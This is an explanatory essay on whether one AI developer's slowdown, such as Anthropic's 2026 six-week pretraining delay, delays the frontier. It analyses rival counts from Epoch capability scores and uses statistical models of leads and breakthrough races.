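# How the number of near-frontier AI developers changes the effect of slowing one of them

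## The question and the argument behind it

Several companies build general-purpose AI systems, and the best systems are usually only months apart in capability. If one company slows its work, the effect on AI as a whole depends on how many other companies there are, how far behind they are, and whether they slow down too. The debate is mostly about companies that regard themselves as more careful than their rivals. If such a company slows down to make its systems safer, a less careful rival may take the lead, and the world could end up worse off than if the company had not slowed down.

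Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, made such a choice in late 2026. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had put off pretraining its next model from November until January at the earliest. Pretraining is the long and costly stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a large body of data. Amodei wanted the time to improve the security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and its alignment (how reliably it acts as its developers intend). He stressed that no security incident had prompted the decision, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) reproduces a passage in which he argued that six weeks is a long time in such a close race,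 because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

The main American developers besides Anthropic are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory; xAI, which Elon Musk founded; and Meta, which owns Facebook. Chinese developers include DeepSeek, a specialist AI company, and Alibaba, an e-commerce group.

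### Frontier, lag and lead

The frontier is the capability of the most capable AI system at a given time, whether or not the public can use it. A developer's lag is how many months ago the frontier was at the level of that developer's current best system. If a company's best system matches the frontier of four months ago, its lag is four months. The leader's lag is zero, and its lead is the second developer's lag. A near-frontier developer is one whose lag does not exceed a stated number of months. The count of such developers depends on that threshold, since a field with three developers within three months of the frontier might have eight within twelve.

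A slowdown is any reduction in one developer's progress, whether the developer chooses it or a government imposes it. Its marginal effect is the difference between two futures that start out alike except that the developer slows in one of them.

A handover occurs when a slowed leader loses first place to a rival. Suppose developer A is three months ahead of developer B, and B keeps its pace. If A stops work for six weeks, B closes half the gap and A still leads. If A stops work for five months, B catches up after three, and A resumes two months behind. Whether a delay like Anthropic's causes a handover therefore depends on whether the delay is longer than the lead at the time.

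### Four ways of slowing down

A fixed delay moves a developer's schedule back by a set time, after which the developer works as fast as before and the loss stops growing. Anthropic's six-week delay is of this kind, with two qualifications from Amodei reported in UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller internal research continued, which would make up for part of the lost time, and Anthropic would extend the delay if its security work had not come far enough by January. The delay may therefore set the company back by less than six weeks of progress, or by much more.

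A developer that works at four fifths of its former speed falls 2.4 months behind its old schedule in the first year and another 2.4 in the second. Recurring short delays have much the same effect. Amodei also announced a delay of this kind. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. Lotz described the rule as experimental. If a company trained such a model every 90 days and stopped all capabilities work for 14 days each time, it would need 104 days to make 90 days' progress, so it would move about 13 percent more slowly. Anthropic's rule bars only the newest model from that work, so it slows progress by less.

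A full stop has no end date. Each month, the developer falls another month behind its old schedule, and if rivals carry on, a handover will eventually happen. Amodei does not propose this. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that pacing means taking enough time to align and safeguard models, and letting outside evaluators confirm that this has happened. It does not mean halting training or technical progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called stopping infeasible and undesirable, in part because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

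Holding back a release while internal work continues is a slowdown only in a loose sense. The system already exists, so the frontier has moved, and only customers, attackers and rivals have to wait for it. The developer gives up revenue, but it can use the unreleased system in its own research and may pull further ahead. Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June 2026, and Amodei later judged that this had probably lost the company much of a lead of several months, according to the critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* by Tech Trenches (2026). If so, the company lost ground in the market, but not necessarily in what it could build.

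The same post contains a fair complaint about evidence. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see when it begins, and the company kept releasing products as usual, including two new models on November 9. Outsiders can observe releases far more easily than training runs, so a held-back release is the easiest slowdown to notice, though it affects the frontier least.

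### The argument against slowing alone

The argument that a careful developer should not slow down by itself has five premises:

1. The developer is at or near the frontier.
2. At least one rival can overtake it during the slowdown.
3. The rival that takes first place is less careful.
4. Which developer leads makes a difference to how AI turns out.
5. The delay gained is worth less than the leadership lost.

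If all five hold, the slowdown does more harm than good. The first four show only that slowing does some harm. Someone can accept all four and still favor the slowdown because they think the time gained outweighs that harm.

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark made a version of this argument in June 2026 in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay about AI systems that might design their own successors. They thought an effective slowdown would probably be good, but one that merely let the least cautious developers catch up "could leave everyone less safe." They wrote that a single company could pause immediately but would achieve much less, because its pause "would change who the front-runner is" without bringing about the wider public deliberation they found missing. A meaningful pause would require several well-resourced developers, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions,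 each able to verify that the others had stopped. It would also need agreed rules on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. They expected that Anthropic would join a pause on those terms.

Favaro and Clark did not say how long a pause would have to be to change the front-runner. If rivals keep going, their claim is true only of pauses longer than the front-runner's lead. This is one way to reconcile the June essay with Anthropic's decision five months later to delay a model without waiting for anyone else. The company may have expected the six-week delay to shorten its lead but not end it. Favaro and Clark also made their point about carelessness conditional, without claiming that the next front-runner would be less cautious.

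By then the argument had already changed company policy. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead," and the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. The reasoning appears in the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the more responsible ones could no longer study safety or benefit the public. Anthropic conceded in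 the same passage that this had not yet happened.

Fear of losing the lead was one reason for the change. The research organization GovAI pointed out another in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level of capability, because the declaration would trigger expensive measures or even a pause. That reason would apply even to a company with no rivals. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, admitted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic had committed to pausing unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

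### Where the premises are open to dispute

A developer can have rivals near the frontier and still pause without being overtaken if its lead is long enough. A developer eight months ahead can stop for three months and stay first, but one that is two weeks ahead can hardly pause at all without losing first place. The claim that a rival can overtake also assumes that rivals would carry on as before, which some people doubt. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate...*, a fictional scenario on the forum LessWrong, drew the objection that worse actors would simply move ahead. Its author replied that a pause by a leading company would itself have a huge impact, and that it is far from obvious that the rest of the world would go on undisturbed.

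Developers can easily deceive themselves about the premise about carelessness. As Felstead observed in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), each company may believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. If five companies all keep going because each believes it is the most careful, at least four are wrong. A developer's sincere confidence in its own caution is therefore weak evidence for the premise, which needs support from something an outsider can check, such as security practices or a record of incidents.

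It also matters which rival takes over. The fastest remaining developer will take the lead, and it may not be the most careless. The claim in Anthropic's policy that the weakest protections set the pace holds only if weak protections make a developer fast, or if every developer close enough to take over has weak ones. Otherwise, the slowed developer should be compared with its nearest rival, and the two may differ little in how careful they are.

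Amodei argues that it matters who leads because of what he calls a "Race to the Top." A company that publishes its safety techniques lets others adopt them, and one that attracts recruits through responsible practices puts pressure on competitors to match it. In his November essay he held that this works best from first place, because the leader has more influence over the others. He also made two concessions there that count against the argument. The mechanism still works to some extent for a company that is not leading, so Anthropic would lose only some of this influence if it handed over the lead. Being ahead "also accelerates the field," a drawback that the five premises leave out.

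In the September essay, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. But he had a coordinated slowdown in mind, and a year is more than eight times as long as six weeks. Felstead thought that a single company's pause would accomplish little. Comparing the delay with the lost leadership requires expressing both in the same unit, such as changes in the probability of a catastrophe, and nobody has measured either that way with any precision.

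A different argument often goes by the same name. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework to pace AI development, acknowledging that competitive pressure keeps any one company from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better for itself by not cooperating, although all would be better off if all cooperated. This explains why a company would be reluctant to slow down, since it would lose money and position, but it does not show that the rest of the world would lose anything. If an equally careful rival took its customers, the slowed company would lose heavily, but that shift would not increase the risk from AI.

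### Two effects of the number of rivals

The more rivals a leading AI developer has close behind it, the less it delays the frontier by slowing down alone. If the leader stops, the frontier stays where it is only until another developer overtakes it, which is likely to happen sooner when more developers are within a few months of the leader. With many close rivals, the frontier may advance almost as fast as it would have without the slowdown.

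With more rivals, it also matters less whether this particular developer leads. Suppose that five others, some of them less careful, will each have an equally capable system within three months even if the careful developer never slows. The careful developer is then less likely to stay ahead for long at full speed, and it competes with more companies for the recruits and customers through which a leader might influence the rest. It therefore loses less if a rival takes the lead.

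Having many close rivals supports the premise that one of them can overtake a developer that slows down, but weakens the premise that it matters much which developer is ahead. Suppose there are only two developers, and a careful one leads a reckless one by ten months. If the careful developer pauses for three months, it delays the frontier and stays ahead, but if it stops entirely, the reckless developer will eventually have the most capable system. If there are instead six developers within two months of each other, stopping one barely delays the frontier and gives up only a small lead. Both the benefit and the harm of slowing one developer shrink as rivals multiply, and which shrinks faster depends first on how many developers there are and how far behind they are.

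## Counting the developers near the frontier

In June 2026, two developers were within a month of the frontier and nine were within a year of it. Which number matters depends on how long the slowdown lasts. Only the closest rivals could take over during a six-week stop, while all of them could during a year-long one. Even with the cut-off fixed, the count depends on how one measures capability and converts differences in capability into months.

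### From a score to a lag

The research organization Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines an AI model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. Epoch fits one statistical model to all the results and infers each benchmark's difficulty from how different AI models perform on it. An AI model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. The units are arbitrary, and only the differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

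The best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, or 1.25 points a month, so dividing a developer's distance from the best score by 1.25 gives its approximate lag in months. In mid-June 2026 the best score was 161.29, for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. Google DeepMind's best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 155.07, which put Google DeepMind 6.22 points, or about 5 months, behind.

The estimated lag depends on how fast the best score is rising. Epoch AI also estimated a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024, which would put Google 5.3 months behind. Progress was much slower before April 2024, when Epoch AI found that the best score's growth rate increased by 90 percent. At the earlier rate, the same 6.22-point gap would have meant a lag of more than nine months.

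The frontier seems to have sped up again in 2026, in which case converting scores at 1.25 points a month overstates recent lags. According to Epoch AI's profile *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, the model ranked third when Google released it in February 2026 but later fell to 38th of 240 models, with a score of 156 against a best score of 173. That 17-point gap converts to 13.6 months, but the true lag must be shorter, because the model was less than a year old and had been about a point from the top at its release. WSOC-TV reported that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was also improving its models faster, at about twice the previous year's rate on well-specified tasks.

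### Two developers or nine

The table below uses Epoch AI scores through June 16, 2026, and converts them to months at 1.25 points a month. Z.ai and Moonshot are Chinese AI companies. The last column shows the range of each developer's lag between spring 2024 and February 2026, measured against a straight trend line rather than the best model at the time. A negative number in that column means a model scored above the line.

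| Developer | Best model | ECI | Lag, June 2026 (months) | Smallest and largest lag to February 2026 (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 0 | −1.6 and 5.7 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 and 7.1 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 5.0 | −0.6 and 7.2 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 5.4 | 5.0 and 19.5 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 6.5 | 3.3 and 10.0 |
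| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 6.9 | no figure |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 | 7.9 | no figure |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 149.7 | 9.2 | 1.8 and 11.9 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 | 9.9 | 1.0 and 11.5 |

The counts follow directly:

| Cut-off | Near-frontier developers | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| 3 months | 2 | the same two |
| 6 months | 4 | also Google DeepMind and Meta |
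| 12 months | 9 | also Alibaba, Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and xAI |

All four developers within six months of the frontier are American, and four of the five that are six to twelve months behind are Chinese. A wider cut-off therefore counts more companies, including some that answer to a different government.

Another way to measure a developer's lag is to count the time since any released model first reached the score of that developer's current best model. This is closer to the definition of lag and gives slightly different counts. A model first matched Muse Spark's score in December 2025, so Meta was 6.1 months behind in mid-June, just outside the six-month cut-off. Anthropic's lag grows from 0.2 months to 1.8, because GPT-5.5 Pro had reached Claude Fable 5's level on April 23 and no model had beaten it since. By this measure, there was one developer within one month, two within three months,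 and three within six months.

The scores also change over time, because Epoch refits its statistical model whenever new results come in, which can change the score of an unchanged AI model. In Epoch AI's scores from late May, GPT-5.5 Pro had 159.35 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 156.63. That put Google 2.2 months behind, less than half its lag in the later scores, and meant that three developers, instead of two, were within three months of the frontier. Even first place is uncertain when the top two scores are close. ProPakistani reported in June that Claude Fable 5 had overtaken GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 to 160, but GPT-5.5 Pro is ahead in the later scores. Epoch's uncertainty interval for Muse Spark runs from 151 to 162, which is equivalent to nine months of progress at the usual rate. Some of that uncertainty probably affects all models alike and cancels out in comparisons, but a count that depends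 on a few tenths of a month is still not very reliable.

The ranges in the last column show how quickly a developer can join the group or drop out of it. Meta was 19.5 months behind in February 2026. In April it released Muse Spark, and by June it was 5.4 months behind. xAI came within a month of the trend line in July 2025 but was almost ten months behind a year later. Between releases, a developer falls another month behind every month, then makes up most or all of the loss on the day of its next release. A rival that looks distant may therefore be one release away from the lead, and a count made just before that release can miss it. The French company Mistral was 17.8 months behind in February 2026, beyond even the widest cut-off.

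Google's position had changed by November. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI within ten days of each other, along with one from Alibaba. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite of many benchmarks. Google, which was five months behind in June, had thus held first place on a major index by the autumn. The two indexes differ too much to calculate an exact lag, but with a cut-off of three months, there were probably at least three near-frontier developers in November.

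### The usual gaps

Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Alibaba's lag of 6.5 months in June 2026 is close to that average, and both figures broadly fit Amodei's range of six to twelve months. The June scores support his picture of a close American race for OpenAI and Anthropic, but less so for Google, which was five months behind, and not at all for xAI, which was almost ten months behind. He also had a reason to stress how close the race was, because that made his company's delay look like a bigger setback.

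Another common comparison is between open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and closed models, which stay on their developers' servers. In early 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones, slightly more than the three months Epoch had found the previous October (Edwards and Emberson, 2026, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*).

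That four-month gap averaged 8 points, which would be 6.4 months at 1.25 points a month. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, Epoch's example of a gap of about this size, came out eight and a half months apart. The point-based and calendar lags differ because the frontier rises in jumps. When GPT-5.5 Pro appeared, the best score rose by 3.4 points in a day. That jump added 2.7 months to a lag converted from points, whereas a lag measured in calendar time grows by only one day per day. The calendar lag is the better guide for a question about slowdowns because it measures how long other developers have actually taken to reach the same level.

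The lag also depends on the skill being measured. On a cybersecurity version of the index, the best open-weight model in October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, trailed the closed frontier by six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. This longer lag is the one to use if the danger is AI that can break into computer systems, and a six-month cut-off would then leave out a developer that counts as near-frontier on general ability.

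Some measures make the field look much tighter. In the Arena ranking, people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which, and their votes are turned into Elo ratings, as used in chess. Stanford HAI (2026), which publishes the annual AI Index, gave the ratings for March 2026 as 1,503 for Anthropic, 1,495 for xAI, 1,494 for Google, 1,481 for OpenAI, 1,449 for Alibaba and 1,424 for DeepSeek. By the standard Elo formula, voters would prefer Anthropic's model to OpenAI's 53 percent of the time and to DeepSeek's 61 percent of the time. But ordinary users often ask questions that all these models answer well, so their votes may be a poor measure of performance on the hardest tasks, where a lead would matter most. xAI was second in this ranking in March but last of the nine developers in the June ECI table.

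### From one leader to a changing lead

OpenAI's GPT-4 was released in March 2023 and led the ECI for about a year. No other developer had matched it by mid-September, six months later, so on the calendar measure OpenAI was the only developer within six months of the frontier until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus took the lead in February 2024. If OpenAI had stopped work in late 2023, the frontier would not have advanced for months. Three years later, with more developers near the frontier, no single developer could have been sure of causing such a delay.

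Since then no model has led for long. The lead changed hands 17 times from February 2024 to June 2026, and the median model held it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Anthropic delayed its pretraining by six weeks, nearly as long as the median model led.

These figures overstate how often the lead passes between companies, because a developer's new model often replaces its own previous one. In the June scores, six more models took first place between GPT-5's release in August 2025 and the following April, but the lead changed companies only twice. Google took it from OpenAI in November 2025 with Gemini 3 Pro, and OpenAI took it back 23 days later with GPT-5.2 Pro. The next three leading models were also OpenAI's. On February 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both released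 models that beat the previous record, and OpenAI's scored 0.3 points higher than Anthropic's.

On this index, OpenAI led for more than six months, though each of its leading models held first place for only weeks. It stayed ahead by releasing new models faster than its rivals could overtake the old ones. A developer in that position could lose first place by skipping a single release, even though its half-year in first place would make its lead look secure.

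### What the count misses

Published scores mostly cover released models, but the frontier includes unreleased ones too. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025, so a count by release date would have lagged the frontier by almost four months. Developers also hold some models back for safety reasons. According to Globaia, METR's November 2026 review of Anthropic's progress estimated a higher trend than Anthropic had published, mainly because METR included newer unreleased models. If the leader has a better unreleased model, its rivals are further behind than the scores suggest, but if a rival has one, the leader may already have lost its lead without outsiders knowing.

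Which developer leads can depend on the benchmark. In results that Anthropic published in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 69.9 to 65.5 percent on a test of programming, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon third. On a test of business workflows, Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 53.9 percent and GPT-6 Astra third with 41.4, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reported. Scores also depend on how much reasoning a model may do before it answers. Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra 57 points on its index at the highest reasoning setting and 43 at the lowest. Developers can also tune their models to do well on popular benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that open-weight developers do this more aggressively. If so, they are further behind than their scores suggest.

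A rival's lag is also a poor guide to whether it has the resources to take the lead. Epoch AI put Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending was growing fourfold each year and OpenAI's threefold. China's six leading AI companies together earned only about a tenth of the AI revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI, so they had far less income to spend on computing.

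Chinese developers have followed closely despite having less computing power. DeepSeek-V4-Pro roughly matched GPT-5's score eight and a half months later, with about a seventh of the training computation by Epoch AI's estimates. More computing power has not guaranteed the lead either. Epoch estimates that xAI's Grok 4 used more than seven times as much training computation as GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored almost three points higher, though both estimates are speculative. But leading is a different task from following, because a follower can see which methods worked and wait for computing to become cheaper, while a leader has to pay for the experiments that fail. A company can therefore stay seven months behind for years without ever being likely to take the lead.

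Some followers may also depend directly on the leader. A developer can train its model on the answers of a rival's model, a technique called distillation, or build on weights that a rival has published. Its lag may then be short only because the rival is moving fast. If the rival stopped, the follower would lose some of what it had been learning from and would slow down too. Such a developer may have the same ECI score as one that would carry on by itself, so we can't tell them apart by their scores. A count of nine near-frontier developers is therefore an upper limit on the number that could advance the frontier without the leader, and nobody outside the companies knows how much lower the true number is.

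### The effective number of developers

If some developers are much likelier than others to lead next, counting each as one gives a misleading total. Economists have the same problem with market shares, where a dominant company and nine tiny ones make ten companies but hardly a competitive market. Their usual solution carries over to AI. Let p be each developer's probability of being the next leader, with the probabilities adding up to 1. The effective number is

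N = 1 / Σp²

where Σp² means the sum of the squared probabilities. If five developers have equal chances of 20 percent, each square is 0.04, the sum is 0.2 and the effective number is 5. Suppose instead that the chances are 40, 30, 20, 5 and 5 percent. The squares are then 0.16, 0.09, 0.04, 0.0025 and 0.0025, which add up to 0.295, and the effective number is about 3.4. Five developers with these unequal chances are as concentrated as 3.4 equal ones would be.

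Squaring gives very little weight to developers with a small chance of leading. If ten developers with a 1 percent chance each replaced the last two in the example, the plain count would rise from 5 to 13, but the effective number would rise only from 3.39 to 3.44. This makes it much easier to choose a cut-off, since including a company with almost no chance of leading hardly changes the effective number.

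When the leader slows down, the effect depends on how concentrated the remaining field is. Suppose the developer with the 40 percent chance stops entirely and the others keep their relative chances. Their probabilities become 50, 33.3, 8.3 and 8.3 percent, and the effective number of possible successors is about 2.7, though there are four. Their relative chances might change, however, because a company that competes mainly for the stopped developer's customers or staff would gain more than the rest.

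The formula is exact, but the probabilities that go into it are guesses. One way to estimate them is from past leads. OpenAI made six of the seven models that set new records from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, and Google made the other. If those shares were the probabilities, the effective number would be only 1.3, at a time when two to four developers were within six months of each other. Such an estimate would also have given Anthropic no chance, seven months before it took first place on the Artificial Analysis index. Equal chances for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would give 3, which seems more accurate for late 2026, though no one has a good way of testing it.

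The effective number also does not measure the time gaps between developers. Three equally likely leaders give an effective number of 3 whether they are two weeks or ten months apart, but the leader would lose first place after a three-month stop only if the gap were two weeks. Estimating how long a slowdown delays the frontier therefore requires those gaps as well as each developer's probability of leading.

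## How much one developer's slowdown delays the frontier

If the leading developer has a two-month lead and stops for six weeks, the frontier falls six weeks behind schedule. If its lead is only two weeks, the same stop delays the frontier by two weeks, because a rival then takes the lead. If any other developer stops, the frontier is not delayed. This assumes that rivals neither speed up nor slow down in response.

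### The frontier as a maximum

These results follow from defining the frontier as the highest capability among developers. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses this definition in a model of two competing AI companies. Each company chooses a speed between zero (pausing) and one (racing). Its capability is the total of its past speeds, and the frontier is the higher of the two capabilities. A company that pauses keeps its capability and can resume at any time.

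Delaying the leader by d months delays the frontier by d months or by the length of the lead, whichever is shorter. If developer A is three months ahead of developer B and pauses for five, the frontier stays where it is for three months, until B catches up, and then advances at B's pace. A falls behind B in the last two months of the pause, but this adds nothing to the frontier's delay. Even if A never resumed, the frontier would be only three months late.

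If A progresses more slowly, the delay to the frontier has the same limit but takes longer to reach it. At four fifths of its former speed, A loses its three-month lead over B in 15 months. Until then, the frontier is delayed as much as A is. After B overtakes A, the frontier advances at B's full speed, and A's slowness adds no further delay.

The frontier reaches a given level of capability when the first developer does. Slowing one developer therefore delays the frontier only if that developer would have been first to that level, and the delay lasts at most until the runner-up gets there. Today's ranking is a poor guide to a slowdown's effect on capabilities that are still years away, because a company in fifth place now might be the first to reach a level two years off.

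### One developer out of N

Nobody knows in advance who will be first to a distant level. Suppose that N developers all have the same chance, and that one of them, picked at random, slows down. The expected delay of the frontier is

(1/N) · E[min(d, lead)]

N is the number of developers, so 1/N is the chance that the slowed developer would have been first. Its delay, d, and the lead are both measured in months, and min is the smaller of the two. E is the expected value, the average over all the ways the field might turn out.

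The expected delay is the average of the delays under each possible lead, which can be shorter than the delay calculated from the average lead. Suppose the leader is equally likely to be one month or five months ahead, and it stops for three months. The frontier then slips by either one month or three, for an average of two. Calculating from the average lead of three months would give a delay of three months, which is 50% too high.

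The number of developers affects this formula in two ways. More developers make it less likely that the slowed one would have been first, which always reduces the expected delay, and they may also change the typical lead. If we know that the slowed developer is the leader, the factor 1/N drops out and only the effect on the lead remains. This is often the relevant case, since the argument against slowing alone is mostly about developers at or near the front.

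### Why the shape of the field matters

When random values are sorted by size, statisticians call the differences between neighboring values spacings. The lead is the spacing between the two largest values. *A Spacing Estimator* (Kreider, 2026) gives exact or approximate average spacings for ten common distributions, and their implications for a field with many developers differ greatly.

The first case is an exponential distribution. Each developer's position is the number of months it is ahead of a common baseline, and the mean position is μ months. Most developers are fairly close to the baseline, a few are well ahead, and there is no limit to how far ahead one can be. The leader's average lead over the second-place developer is μ months, however many developers there are.

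If developers' positions are exponentially distributed, adding more developers does not bring the runner-up closer to the leader on average. *Spacings Around An Order Statistic* (Nagaraja, Bharath and Zhang, 2017) sets out the well-known result that, among N independent exponential values with mean μ, the gap just below the i-th smallest averages μ/(N − i + 1). Gaps low in the ranking shrink as N grows, but for the top value i equals N, so the gap below it averages μ. The same holds for light bulbs with exponential lifetimes. An old bulb has the same expected remaining life as a new one, so when only one bulb is still burning, it will last another μ months on average, regardless of how many others have failed.

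Removing one developer at random therefore delays the frontier by μ/N months on average. For μ = 3, that is 1.5 months with two developers, 0.75 with four and 0.375 with eight. The average delay shrinks only because the chance of picking the leader falls. Stopping a known leader would delay the frontier by three months in each case.

Now suppose that positions are uniform, so a developer is equally likely to be anywhere within a range of w months. There is then a limit to how far ahead anyone can be, perhaps because all developers depend on the same chips and published methods. On average, N developers divide the range into N + 1 equal parts, so the average lead is w/(N + 1), and removing a random developer delays the frontier by an average of w/(N(N + 1)) months. For w = 6, that is 1 month with two developers, 0.3 with four and 0.08 with eight. Going from two developers to eight divides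 the effect by 12, compared with 4 in the exponential case. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes a well-known AI race model by Armstrong and colleagues in which each company's capability also has a fixed maximum, and a minimum of zero.

A bell-shaped distribution falls in between. For the logistic distribution, which resembles the normal distribution but has somewhat fatter tails, Kreider's formula gives an average lead of N/(N − 1) times a fixed scale. As developers are added, the lead shrinks at first and then hardly changes.

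With heavy tails, where one developer may be very far ahead, the average lead grows with the number of developers, N. Each added developer could be far ahead of the rest, and this possibility raises the average lead more than closer spacing among developers lowers it. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, which economists use for large fortunes. Kreider's approximation for the gap between the top two grows as a power of N, though it was up to 18 percent too low in his simulations. The table uses the exact formula, with a Pareto exponent of 2 and a minimum position of 2.25 months, so that the average lead with two developers is again three months.

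| Shape of the field | Average lead in months at N = 2, 4, 8 | Average delay in months from removing a random developer at N = 2, 4, 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform over 6 months | 2.0, 1.2, 0.67 | 1.0, 0.30, 0.08 |
| Logistic, scale 1.5 months | 3.0, 2.0, 1.7 | 1.5, 0.50, 0.21 |
| Exponential, mean 3 months | 3.0, 3.0, 3.0 | 1.5, 0.75, 0.375 |
| Pareto, exponent 2 | 3.0, 4.1, 5.7 | 1.5, 1.03, 0.72 |

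These numbers are illustrative; nobody has estimated μ, w or the other parameters for AI developers. In every row, removing a random developer delays the frontier less as N rises. But if the leader stops, more rivals can shorten the delay, lengthen it or leave it unchanged, depending on the shape.

When tails are heavy, the average lead is also a poor guide to the typical lead. In the Pareto example with eight developers, the leader is more than a year ahead in only about one field in ten, but those fields account for more than half of the average lead of 5.7 months. Stopping the leader would usually delay the frontier by much less than the average, and occasionally by far more.

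The record is too short to settle which distribution is right, but it rules out the narrowest one, a uniform spread over six months, because OpenAI's GPT-4 went unmatched by any other developer for about 11 months. An exponential distribution with a mean of three months would produce a lead that long about once in 40 draws. Leads have been much shorter since then, but a large new advance could open another long one, and a heavy-tailed distribution allows for that.

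### Short delays and long ones

For a full stop, min(d, lead) equals the lead, but most of a shorter delay may fit within the lead. In the exponential case with a mean of three months, slowing the leader by d months delays the frontier by an average of 3(1 − e^(−d/3)) months. A slowdown of a month and a half delays the frontier by 1.2 months on average, about 40 percent of the effect of a permanent stop. A three-month slowdown delays it by 1.9 months, a six-month slowdown by 2.6, and a permanent stop by 3.

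In the uniform case, even a short stop by the leader delays the frontier less when there are more developers. If two developers are spread over six months and the leader stops for a month and a half, the frontier is delayed by 1.16 months on average. With eight developers, the average delay is 0.62 months.

The chance of a handover follows a similar pattern. In the uniform case, a leader that stops for a month and a half loses first place 44 percent of the time with two developers, 68 percent with four and 90 percent with eight. In the exponential case, the chance is 39 percent for any number of developers. A leader considering such a pause therefore learns little about this risk from the number of its rivals unless it also knows how they are spread out, and it would do better to measure its lead directly.

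### A race to a single breakthrough

Capability may also depend on a breakthrough whose timing no one can predict. If developers are all looking for the same breakthrough and none can tell how close it is, knowing who leads today may not help much in predicting who will find it.

*Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) presents a classic model of a race in which several identical firms compete for one innovation. Each firm's spending gives it a constant chance of succeeding per unit of time, and the first to succeed takes the prize. These chances add up, so if each of N developers has a chance of h per month, their combined rate is Nh and the expected wait for a breakthrough is 1/(Nh) months. If one developer stops, the expected wait rises to 1/((N − 1)h) months, a proportional increase of 1/(N − 1). That is 100 percent with two developers, 33 percent with four and 14 percent with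 eight.

These percentages apply to a wait that also depends on N. Suppose each developer would need 24 months on average if it worked alone. With two developers, the expected wait is 12 months, and stopping one adds another 12. With four, the expected wait is six months, and stopping one adds two. With eight, the expected wait is three months, and stopping one adds 0.43 months, or about 13 days. But new developers may divide up the same researchers and chips instead of adding to them. If the expected wait were 12 months however many developers shared the work, stopping one would add 12 months with two developers, 4 with four and 1.7 with eight.

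The rule about the smaller of the delay and the lead still holds here. The lead is the time between the first developer finding the breakthrough and the next one finding it independently, which averages 1/((N − 1)h) months. Multiplying this by 1/N, the chance that the stopped developer would have been first, gives the same 12, 2 and 0.43 months. Nobody can see this lead beforehand, because every developer still searching has the same prospects as on the first day. In the earlier examples, an observer could at least try to measure who was ahead.

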